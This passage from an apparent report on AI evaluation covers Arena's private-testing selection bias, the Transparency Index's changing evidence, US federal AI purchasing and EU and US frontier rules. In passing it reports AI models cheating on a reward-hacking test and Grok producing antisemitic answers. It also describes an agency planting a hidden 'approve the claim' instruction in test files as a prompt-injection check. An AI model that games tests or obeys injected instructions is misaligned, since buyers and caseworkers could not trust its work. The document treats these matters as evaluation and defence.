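*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million votes cast between January 2024 and April 2025 on 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers found that some developers had entered several unreleased versions of a model under code names, seen the scores and published only the score they preferred. They counted 27 private versions that Meta entered from January to March 2025 and 10 that Google entered in the same period. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

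Meta ran its tests just before it released Llama 4. It then made public one model, which ranked second, according to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Users were puzzled because the model seemed worse to them than some lower-ranked ones. One likely reason, given in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation that differed from the one it released. A buyer who chose Llama 4 for its rank would have received a different model from the one that earned that rank.

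Private tests also give developers data by letting them collect the prompts users send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of the votes, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. The site had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

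The researchers tested whether Arena data helps by training a model on mixtures with different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Gains on other tasks were limited, which suggests the model had mostly adapted to the kind of prompt Arena users write.

Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks. They disclose this and say they started the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of their models less often than closed models. Most of the votes in the study come from public data, so others can check that part. The count of private versions is based on a much smaller sample of about 5,800 votes the researchers collected from the site themselves.

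### Why the best of many equal entries scores too high

Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200. By chance, some copies will score above 1,200 and others below. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will nearly always be above the model's true score.

The expected size of this error is the standard error times a multiplier that grows with the number of copies the developer enters. For normally distributed errors, the multiplier is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. The table applies these multipliers to the standard errors for 1,000 and 3,000 votes.

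| Identical copies tested | Expected best score, 1,000 votes each | Expected best score, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 | 1,204 |
| 3 | 1,209 | 1,205 |
| 10 | 1,217 | 1,210 |
| 27 | 1,222 | 1,213 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 1,214 |

The published confidence interval describes only the chance error in one score, so it doesn't account for the 26 scores that the developer discarded.

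Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena, the company that now runs the site, replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the two confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, since two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time at this level of precision. But a developer that can choose between the scores still gains from that noise.

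The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. That gap is slightly larger than chance would likely produce, so one version probably did suit Arena's voters better.

### How much private testing can add

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also includes a simulation, but the paper's text inconsistently reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily and that this choice determines the result. The arithmetic supports this objection, because a gain of 100 points from testing 10 versions would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, six times the chance error after 1,000 votes. Most of that spread would have to come from real differences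 between the versions.

Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. This is close to the 14 points in the table, and the difference could be due to ties between models, which make scores less noisy. So a developer that tests dozens of equally good versions could plausibly gain 10 to 25 points from selection, but a gain of 100 points is implausible.

If the versions really differ, the developer also gains by finding the one that voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers identify their best model. That is reasonable if the developer releases the version it tested and buyers want what the voters want. But a buyer concerned with safety may want something different, since voters could prefer a model that sounds confident or rarely refuses, and private testing would help the developer find that model.

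Arena also says that the selection effect disappears as new votes arrive. How quickly this happens depends on whether it keeps the old votes. Suppose it keeps them, and the best of 50 identical copies starts 14 points too high after 3,000 votes. Another 3,000 votes would halve the error, and 27,000 new votes would reduce it to about 1.4 points. If Arena counted only votes cast after the release, the error would disappear at once.

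Arena disputed the researchers' figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The researchers' figure covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight ones brings their estimate to 38.6%, close to Arena's. Arena also rejects the charge of favouritism. It says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer can enter as many versions as the system can handle, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Even when the same policy applies to everyone, it favours large developers because they have more versions to enter.

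### What Arena changed and who pays it

The researchers asked for five changes. LMArena (2025), as the company was then called, updated its policy that September.

| Recommendation | Policy of September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every tested version | Developers receive results privately and may withdraw a version |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit beyond the system's capacity |
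| Retire closed, open-weight and open-source models at equal rates | No equal rates |
| Choose which models to show by how uncertain their scores are | Uncertainty raises a model's chance of appearing, but so does a high score |
| List every retired model | A public list of all retired models |

If the company tested a model before release, it also marks the model's score as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" arrive. It first proposed doing this only for models with more than ten versions in testing, so the final rule covers more models. But the proposal specified 2,000 new votes, while the policy gives no number. Readers also can't see how many versions a developer tried, which they would need to estimate the selection effect.

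Like Gray Swan, Arena earns money from developers it ranks. It began selling evaluations in September 2025, and its annualised revenue reached $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers. In October 2026 Arena raised a further $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (UA.News, *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*).

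Customers pay by usage, so Arena's revenue grows with the number of prompts and votes they run through the platform, according to the research firm Sacra. A strict limit on private testing could cost Arena money, which gives it a reason to prefer a label such as "preliminary" instead.

These questions now affect a safety ranking too, because Arena has added an alignment category. It scores models on problems such as unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished work. OpenAI models lead the preliminary results, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* quotes the company as saying that the world needs a neutral third party to measure safety and that it is taking on this role. If its rules on private testing apply to the new category, a developer could enter several versions of a model and release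 the one in which users happened to notice the least misbehaviour. Buyers should ask how many versions each developer tested before relying on a small lead.

### The Transparency Index changes its evidence

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. A company might earn a point for disclosing the size of its training data or its policy on protecting whistleblowers. The index measures how open a company is about its model, so a company with an unsafe model can still score well.

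The Foundation Model Transparency Index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in the 2025 edition, the latest. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reported the fall simply as a decline in disclosure. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) added that the criteria had changed and that readers should interpret the drop with care. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) shows that the companies scored and the source of the evidence had also changed.

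| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies ranked | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that wrote their own report | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

For the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include information the companies had never published. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This new information accounted for about half of the points that AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer each received.

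Much of the 21-point rise therefore came from the researchers' request for reports. It was still a gain in openness, because the researchers published those reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reasonably concludes that the index helps to improve transparency. But the rise doesn't show that companies had become more willing to disclose information unprompted, and half as many wrote reports the following year.

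### How much of the fall in 2025 was real

Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and six of them were also in the first.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | IBM |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Writer |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | AI21 Labs |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Index researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Google |
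| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Meta |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Index researchers |

The average score of the nine companies that stayed in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 55 to 49, while the average for the whole table fell by 17 points. The remaining drop of about 11 points came from changes in which companies the researchers ranked. The five companies that left had an above-average mean score, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) had low scores. None of those four wrote its own report.

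Even the 6-point drop reflects changes in both companies' openness and the scoring method. The researchers made several indicators stricter because they thought the old ones rewarded useless disclosures, so a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

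Some of the decline is certainly real. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but none in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Mistral's main model in the 2024 edition was open-weight, and its main model in 2025 was closed. These examples compare answers to the same question, so they are better evidence of reduced openness than the totals are.

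The researchers could separate the effect of reduced disclosure from the effect of the new criteria by scoring one year's evidence under both sets of criteria. Suppose a company scores 60 in 2024, and its 2025 disclosures earn 52 points under the old criteria and 40 under the new ones. Reduced disclosure would then account for 8 points of its 20-point fall, and the new criteria would account for the other 12. Without this comparison, a regulator shouldn't cite the 17-point fall as a measure of how much less companies disclose.

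### Who writes the report

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and those that didn't averaged 25. Wan and colleagues give two explanations. Companies that write reports can reveal facts that outsiders couldn't find, and those that decline may be more secretive anyway.

They checked the second explanation with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as terms of use or downloadable model weights, so writing a report can't help much. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. The first group does seem more open, but its relative lead is much smaller here than in the full index. With 13 companies and six indicators, this is only a rough indication that supplying the evidence raises scores.

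Companies that wrote their own reports had the greatest advantage on indicators about how they build their models, including the training data and computing power they use. They were the only companies to earn a point on 59% of those indicators, compared with 17% of indicators about the model itself.

Outside researchers also miss things that companies have published. For the six companies without reports, Wan and colleagues searched for information themselves and also ran an AI agent. The agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company and missed information that the researchers had found on 8. They combined the results, but both searches may have missed some public information.

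All 13 companies could then respond to their initial scores. Their responses raised the average score by 9.7 points and AI21 Labs' score by 19. Disagreement between scorers was a smaller problem, since the two researchers who separately scored each indicator agreed 89.4% of the time (Cohen's kappa of about 0.75).

Writing a report for the Foundation Model Transparency Index doesn't guarantee a good score. In 2025, Anthropic didn't write one but still scored higher than Google, OpenAI and Meta, which did. Anthropic still participated to some extent, because it discussed its initial score extensively with the researchers.

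### Rules that limit the influence of participation

A publisher can limit selection by registering every version before testing it and later publishing all the scores. It could wait until the release to publish them, since developers may object to revealing unreleased products. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related safeguard, that evaluators commit to the test and its answers in advance and run every model under the same supervised conditions. Limiting developers to three versions would also help. If the versions were identical and each received 1,000 votes, the expected error would fall from 22 points with 27 versions to 9 with three. Counting only votes cast after the release would remove this error, though developers could still choose the version that best suits Arena's voters.

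When companies supply evidence for their scores, the publisher should set one deadline, search for every company's public information in the same way, and print the score before and after the company responds. Readers could then see, for example, that one company earned 40 points from public documents while another earned 25 and added 15 in its reply. Both totals are legitimate, but a buyer that wants to monitor a supplier for years may care more about what the supplier publishes without being asked.

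An index should also score companies that decline to take part. The index's researchers contacted 23 companies, scored six non-participants from public evidence and left out ten others, including Microsoft and Nvidia. If those ten had averaged 25 points, as the six did, the overall average would have been 34 instead of 41. Leaving companies out also rewards them for not cooperating, and AILuminate created the same incentive by letting sponsors choose whether to appear. The publisher should therefore choose the companies before it knows which will cooperate, score all of them and mark the ones that declined. The AI Safety Index already grades companies that ignore its survey.

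A low score for a company that did not respond is still a better reason to question the supplier than to exclude it. Unlike publishers, buyers can require every bidder to complete the same disclosure form, so they know that any blank answer was the supplier's choice.

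## United States federal purchasing: what buyers test for themselves

US federal agencies must request certain documents from every vendor that offers them a language model. They can also try many models on a government platform before buying one. A public ranking is therefore only one of several sources of evidence, although it may be the easiest for an agency without its own experts to use.

### USAi: trying models before buying

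The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for the federal government, launched a platform called USAi in August 2025. On it, agency staff can use models from several developers in their ordinary work, and their agency can then buy the one it prefers through the usual federal marketplace. USAi started with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and by September it had added models from Amazon and Microsoft.

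GSA runs three checks before it admits a model to USAi, according to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*. It looks for safety problems such as hate speech, measures how well the model answers questions, and attacks the model to test its safeguards. Agencies can then compare the admitted models and see which have the highest and lowest bias scores (FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025)).

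A dashboard also shows how likely a model is to disclose information it shouldn't. Agencies can rerun the evaluations to check for drift, a decline in a model's performance over time. In FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions*, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said the agency had no general advice on how often to rerun them because that depends on the use.

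In March 2026 GSA signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests advanced models. (The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) GSA says that the Center will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work, and that the two will write checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) adds that they will build tools to measure performance after deployment.

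USAi's scores may suit federal work better than those of a public leaderboard, but outsiders can't judge how precise they are. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that GSA didn't answer questions about its evaluation methods or whether it would publish the results. An agency that sees a small difference in bias scores should ask GSA how many prompts it used and who or what judged the answers. GSA began charging agencies a fee plus usage costs for the platform in September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Begins Charging Agencies for USAi* (2026).

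### How GSA handled Grok

GSA launched USAi without xAI's Grok. A month earlier, Grok had given antisemitic and pro-Hitler answers after xAI apparently changed its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's question. In FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*, Whitman said GSA wanted to test Grok first with no system prompt, then an ordinary one, then a "negative" one. GSA would evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and take the results to a safety board, which would consider the two models as a family.

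Varying the system prompt was a sensible response to this incident. A leaderboard that tests a model under one set of instructions can easily miss a failure that appears only under another. Approving whole model families is riskier, because related models can behave differently. On Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, for example, one Gemini 4 model cheated in 8.0% of runs and another in 18.6%.

GSA's review for USAi doesn't seem to have controlled whether agencies could buy Grok. FedScoop reported in September 2025 that the model was still under review. xAI signed an 18-month contract that month to supply it for $0.42 per agency, according to *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026). By March 2026 xAI still wasn't on USAi's list of vendors, but Grok was available on a Pentagon platform with more than 3 million users. Hickok isn't a neutral observer,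 because her organisation had campaigned against the government's use of Grok.

A good safety grade doesn't help a vendor that can't agree with the buyer on contract terms. FedScoop reported in March 2026 that a clash with the Pentagon had led to a government-wide ban on Anthropic, which then held first place in the AI Safety Index. The dispute was apparently about whether the government could use Anthropic's technology for any lawful purpose.

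### What M-26-04 requires from vendors

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, set rules for buying language models in December 2025. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), implements an executive order against "woke AI". It has two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory.
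- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be nonpartisan, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into their answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

Agencies have to write both principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. National security systems are exempt. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

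Benchmark scores can enter at two levels:

| When | What the agency requests | Where scores appear |
|---|---|---|
| Every purchase | Acceptable use policy, model or system documentation, user guidance and a way to report bad answers | The documentation often includes some, but the vendor can choose which |
| When the agency wants more assurance | Details of training, filters and changes by resellers, as well as evaluation results | The agency may ask for the vendor's scores on bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy |

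M-26-04 sets no minimum score and names no benchmark. This material is mainly meant to confirm that a model complies with the principles. A footnote also allows agencies to use it more broadly when comparing bids, but only if the solicitation (the document that invites bids) includes relevant evaluation factors. An agency that wants a leaderboard score to count should therefore say so in the solicitation.

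The requested scores come from vendors' own evaluations, and vendors can choose which test to cite as evidence of truthfulness. AA-Omniscience is the closest match to the truth-seeking principle, but a vendor could cite MASK or Vectara's test instead. None of the three tests measures neutrality.

M-26-04 gives paired prompts on political topics as an example of a neutrality test. Suppose a tester writes 200 pairs, each asking for the best case for a policy and the best case against it. Judges find the two answers equally helpful in 156 pairs, the left-wing answer better in 30 and the right-wing answer better in 14. A neutral model would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time. The agency would still have to decide how large an imbalance is unacceptable, since a large enough test can detect a trivial one.

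### "Truthful" without a test

Hickok mainly criticizes OMB for requiring truthfulness without explaining how to establish it. Vendors evaluate themselves, often on benchmarks the industry wrote, and the memorandum doesn't specify how detailed their documents must be. She points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, and that its later card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias".

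Parts of her argument go too far. Buyers only need to know how often a model's answers are right, which tests such as AA-Omniscience can measure, even if, as she writes, language models have no mechanism for determining whether something is factual. She also objects that complaints about bad answers go only to the vendor. M-26-04 requires agencies to set up a process for their own staff to report violations, though it gives the public no channel to the government.

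Vendors also object to the AI clause in GSA's proposed purchasing rule. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes more than 75 comments on the rule. Companies complained about undefined terms such as "unbiased AI principles". A contractors' coalition said that firms that resell or host someone else's model generally can't guarantee its neutrality. Nvidia warned that the rule would exclude open-weight models, because their developers may have no relationship with the government and no way to meet its terms.

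These companies would benefit from looser rules, but a clear test would address part of their complaint as well as Hickok's. A contract could require a model to answer at least 90% of a hidden set of questions about agency policy correctly and no more than 3% incorrectly. The vendor would know what it had to achieve, and the agency could prove a breach. An early version of GSA's clause would have given the government the right to test models for bias, truthfulness and safety, but an agency would need people who can design tests to make much use of that right.

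### Agencies without experts

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that experts who can help agencies buy AI, such as data scientists, are scarce. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO interviewed officials at five agencies and examined 13 AI purchases at four of them. Officials at all five said that limited access to such experts made it harder to buy AI. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a team buying software to help assess benefit claims struggled to set effective criteria for choosing a vendor. The 13 purchases aren't a representative sample, but the agencies included some of the government's more experienced AI buyers.

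Some purchases also started with the vendor instead of the agency. When GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, the vendor offered a chatbot that GSA hadn't asked for. Such offers can get new technology into use quickly, but an agency that never wrote down what a chatbot should do has no requirements to test it against. In another case, emergency management officials used an existing contract to meet a deadline and then couldn't require the vendor to run tests after the award.

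An agency in this position has good reason to rely on a public ranking, which is free and needs no staff. Low prices make this more tempting, because even a small test costs more than a licence priced at $1 or less, as some were under GSA's deals.

GAO doesn't mention a public leaderboard in its account of the 13 purchases. This is weak evidence about how much influence rankings have now, because the contracts date from 2018 to early 2025, before most of today's safety leaderboards existed, and several of the systems analyse images or network traffic. Officials can also consult a ranking without recording it. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*, written for public buyers in many countries, recommends asking about accuracy and known failure modes but doesn't name any ranking. The Amsterdam officials said that scores would incline them towards the top model, but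 they didn't describe a purchase that a leaderboard had decided.

Officials working on Maven, a military system for analysing images, gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger ones. OMB's earlier memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, encourages testing before an award. It also says that agencies' test data should be as close as possible to the data in real use and that vendors shouldn't have access to it. Public leaderboards with hidden items can meet the second condition but rarely the first.

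### What NIST's draft says about testing

NIST AI 800-2 is the closest thing to a federal manual for this kind of test. It covers automated benchmarks and has three parts.

Evaluators should write down what property they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether each benchmark measures that property directly or is only a proxy for it. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, automated benchmarks work best for stable tasks with checkable answers and less well for tasks that are subjective or involve people.

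Evaluators should run the test under conditions that are comparable across models and resemble real use. They also have to control costs, since a model allowed to reason for longer may score better. They have to guard against cheating too, and internet access is an especially important choice because a model may find the answers online.

Reports should include confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims beyond what the benchmark tested. The draft also suggests considering the release of item-level results, which buyers need for paired comparisons.

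The Princeton University researchers who commented on the draft argue that one run per task isn't enough for agents. Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time. If one always fails on the same tasks, the agency can give those tasks to staff, but if the other fails on different tasks each time, staff have to check all of its work. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily since early 2024, while consistency and related properties had barely improved. Their preliminary results suggest that a buyer should use many tasks and repeat each one several times.

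NIST published the draft in January 2026 as voluntary guidance and took comments until the end of March. It was still a draft in July, when Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) referred evaluators to it for testing agents. The Singapore document does not cover how to interpret results, which is the part a procurement officer most needs.

Two newer NIST projects could help agencies test models for their own purposes. In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for building customised assessments, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts with one-size-fits-all tests. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* explains that NIST's programme for testing models on hidden data also lets organisations submit their own datasets and see how leading models perform on them. The programme's initial tasks cover quantum science,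 genomics and public safety, and are for models that read images, so an agency that wants help with letters and forms can't rely on it yet.

### The government evaluator's own interests

Unlike Gray Swan and Arena, the Center at NIST doesn't depend on selling tests to developers, but it has other ties to them. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as the industry's main point of contact in the US government. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and had just signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also develops tests with Scale AI, whose customers include developers. Their first joint benchmark has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

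National interest is a more serious concern when the government compares American models with Chinese ones. The Center supports a White House plan to strengthen American leadership in AI, and a GSA official told FedScoop that USAi focuses mainly on American-made models. A finding that a Chinese model is less safe would suit that policy. The finding could still be correct, and the government may have good security reasons to avoid the model. But readers should check the test conditions before accepting the reported size of the safety gap.

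Buyers can check whether the evaluator tested both models with comparable filters. They can also check the choice of topics, since a test on Chinese political history would probably favour an American model more than a test on summarising tax forms would. The Center could address doubts about either by publishing its settings and letting a laboratory in another country rerun a sample of the test.

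The Center's security evaluations may also cover a different version of a model than the one an agency buys. Developers often give the Center models with reduced safeguards so that it can measure dangerous abilities. The results don't show how often the commercial version would refuse harmful requests.

### A worked purchase: from twelve models to one

Suppose a benefits agency wants a model to summarise claim files for its caseworkers, who will check each summary before making a decision. The agency has twelve models to choose from and plans to test each one on 400 files. A reader needs about ten minutes to check a summary, so testing all twelve would take 800 hours of reading. Using a leaderboard to narrow the choice to four models could reduce that to about 267 hours.

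In its solicitation, the agency names two public tests and the version of each that it will use. It will drop a model if the whole 95% confidence interval for its hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard is above 15%. Because claimants' letters could contain hidden instructions, it will also drop a model if attackers clearly succeed within 15 attempts more than half the time on Gray Swan's prompt injection test. The agency could also use FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard as a filter, but help with weapons is a minor concern for this tool.

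These limits are deliberately loose because the public tests use different documents and attacks from the ones the agency will face, and a model dropped now won't be considered again. Loose limits also mean that a publisher would have to distort a good model's score greatly to get it removed. Models without a public score stay in, because a missing score isn't a failure. The hallucination limit removes four models, the prompt injection limit removes two, and price removes two more.

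For its own test, the agency picks 400 closed files at random from all its offices. The vendors have never seen these files. The agency runs each finished system with the instructions and filters that caseworkers will use, since these can change the result. Readers look for material errors, such as a wrong date or payment, without knowing which system wrote the summary, and a second reader checks a sample of their verdicts. A model passes only if the upper end of the Wilson confidence interval for its error rate is below 10%.

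| Model | Place on the public hallucination ranking | Summaries with a material error | Wilson 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5th | 12 of 400 (3.0%) | 1.7% to 5.2% | Passes |
| B | 1st | 22 of 400 (5.5%) | 3.7% to 8.2% | Passes |
| C | No score | 30 of 400 (7.5%) | 5.3% to 10.5% | Doesn't pass |
| D | 3rd | 54 of 400 (13.5%) | 10.5% to 17.2% | Fails clearly |

Model C might meet the limit, but the test hasn't shown that it does. The agency could test it on more files if A and B were unsuitable.

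Both models summarised the same files, so the agency compares their results file by file. Both made errors on nine files, only A on three, and only B on 13. This gives a 95% interval of 0.6 to 4.4 points for the 2.5-point difference. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would widen the interval to between −0.3 and 5.3 points, and chance could then explain the difference. The agency therefore chooses A, although B leads the public ranking. On 100,000 claims a year, choosing B would have given caseworkers roughly 600 to 4,400 more faulty summaries to catch.

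The agency also adds a hidden instruction to 100 other files, telling the model to approve the claim. Model A never follows it. But by the rule of three, up to about 3% of such attempts could succeed, so the agency doesn't let the model change claim records.

Finally, the agency writes the 10% limit into the contract as a condition of payment and sets aside another 400 unused files. When the vendor updates the model, the agency can repeat the test on those files instead of waiting for a leaderboard to cover the new version.

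## Frontier AI regulation: where a public score can count as evidence

Regulators of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, depend largely on what developers disclose. A benefits agency can test a model on its own files, but these regulators have no such files for the risks that worry them most, such as a model helping someone make a nerve agent. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They report that most risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have started to make some practices legal requirements. The new rules cover what developers must test, publish and report, but none sets a minimum score on a public leaderboard.

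### European duties on testing

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the Union. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests; to assess and reduce systemic risks; and to report serious incidents. But the Act doesn't specify which tests provide meaningful evidence, as Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*.

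The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess four risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Benchmarks are one of several acceptable methods, along with expert attacks and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they searched early and found nobody suitable.

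The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict a model's sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### American frameworks and audits

American rules put more weight on documents, and Illinois is the first state to require outside audits.

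| Rule | Main duties for large developers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
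| White House accord | Form an internal safety team and hire outside auditors | Voluntary, due by 31 December 2026 |

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

Six companies promised to hire auditors in the accord they signed with the White House in September 2026. The deadline for hiring them is a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, so the first audit contracts may not reflect those standards.

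OpenAI presents its agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) as meeting its commitments under the accord. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the terms fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Where benchmarks already have a legal role

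None of these rules gives a public ranking legal weight, but the European Commission can consider benchmarks when it decides whether a model has systemic risk. Those benchmarks measure capability, so a good result can give a developer more duties. Ranking first on a safety leaderboard does not remove any duties.

The Code also uses benchmarks to determine whether a new model is at least as safe as an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on relevant capability tests must be no higher than the earlier model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer runs those tests itself, so a leaderboard could at most help the Commission check the results.

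A leaderboard can also prompt an investigation. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a reasoned alert about a model, and nothing prevents the panel from citing a public score. The Commission would still have to establish the facts itself.

### What common benchmarks leave uncovered

A public score is useful under the Code only if it measures one of the Code's risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked 194,955 questions from six benchmarks against the abilities and tendencies listed in the Code. A language model labelled every question, and the researchers grouped the labels by systemic risk.

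| Systemic risk | Questions counted | Share of the total | Questions on the most relevant abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

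The 88.2% for manipulation greatly overstates the coverage. Most of those questions count because a wrong answer could be a hallucination, and most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects. A wrong answer to a chemistry question doesn't show that a model manipulates people. Similarly, 813 of the 844 questions on loss of control carry the label "misalignment", but they mostly test knowledge of ethical theories.

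The choice of benchmarks explains much of the gap. Prandi and colleagues started from the tests that five large developers report most often, and 59% of the questions come from MMLU. They didn't include tests such as FORTRESS or FAR.AI's, which cover weapons and cyberattacks directly. The study therefore shows that the benchmarks developers usually report can't demonstrate compliance, but not whether more specialised ones could help.

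The labels are also least certain for the most striking findings. On a sample of 597 questions, the labelling model agreed well with human experts (Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies). But if only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern CBRN weapons, a sample of that size would usually contain none of them, so the check provides little evidence of how well the model recognises such questions. Still, the model would have to miss many of them to change the overall finding.

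### A dashboard for the Code's four risks

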